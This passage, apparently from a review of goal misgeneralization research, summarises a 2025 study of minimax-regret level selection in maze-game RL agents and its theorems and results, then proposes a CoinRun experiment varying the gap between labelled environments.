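If conflicts are rare, training can concentrate on the levels where the agent does badly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) select levels by regret, the gap between the best possible expected return in a level and the agent's own. They scale returns to between 0 and 1, call the wrong goal a proxy goal, and call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy can lose reward there.

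Their first theorem concerns ordinary training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest average return. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training levels are distinguishing, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere meets this standard. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, that policy loses at most 0.01 on average, but an adversary that selects only those levels could expose a loss of up to 1.

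The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of the available levels. This follows almost immediately from the definitions. The policy observes the level, so an ideal policy has zero regret in every level, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level. Reaching a given $\varepsilon$ is much harder in the worst level than on average, so the guarantee's practical value depends on the training algorithm.

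Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, agents needed keys to open chests, and chests were usually plentiful, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The share of distinguishing training levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points, and every test level was distinguishing.

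Ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods, which store high-regret levels and train on them, all succeeded in the corner game at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most advanced one also makes small edits to stored levels. When it could compute each level's best possible return exactly, it was robust in all three games at every positive share tested.

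When the best possible return wasn't known exactly, the methods had to estimate it from the highest return so far. This failed in the key game, where agents rarely happened to do well in the distinguishing levels. The estimates made those levels look less promising than they were, and ordinary training did better than the editing method. If there were no distinguishing levels to start with, selection could succeed only if the edits created them.

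Regret-based selection lowers the average strength of the proxy by training on distinguishing levels more often. It needs no environment labels or prior knowledge of the proxy, but it keeps a regret estimate for each level and requires correct rewards in the rare levels. It resembles Group DRO but minimises the worst regret, as Agarwal and Zhang proposed, instead of the worst loss. Using regret matters here because some mazes are unsolvable, and an adversary that selects for the lowest return could keep choosing them.

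### The missing test of the gap

| Experiment | What varied | Information used to separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tie training | average strength | none during training |
| Selected ties | choice of ties at a fixed number | the model's margin on each tie |
| Feature strength | the pair of features, always in agreement | none |
| Coin in random places | average strength | none |
| Wider range of coin or cheese positions | average strength | none |
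| Regret-based selection | average strength, adjusted during training | estimated regret in each level |

None of these experiments varied the gap between environments while holding the average fixed, and none varied the number of labelled environments. Nor did any train a language-model agent to act in varied environments. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might reduce goal misgeneralisation, but they did not test this.

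A test in CoinRun could use two labelled sets of levels. The coin would be in a random place in 5% of the levels in each set, or in 1% of one set and 9% of the other. Ordinary training should do about equally well in both cases. A method that penalises differences in regret between the sets could benefit from the wider gap, because a policy that always runs right would have higher regret in the 9% set. Penalising differences in return would be less reliable, since one set might contain harder levels.
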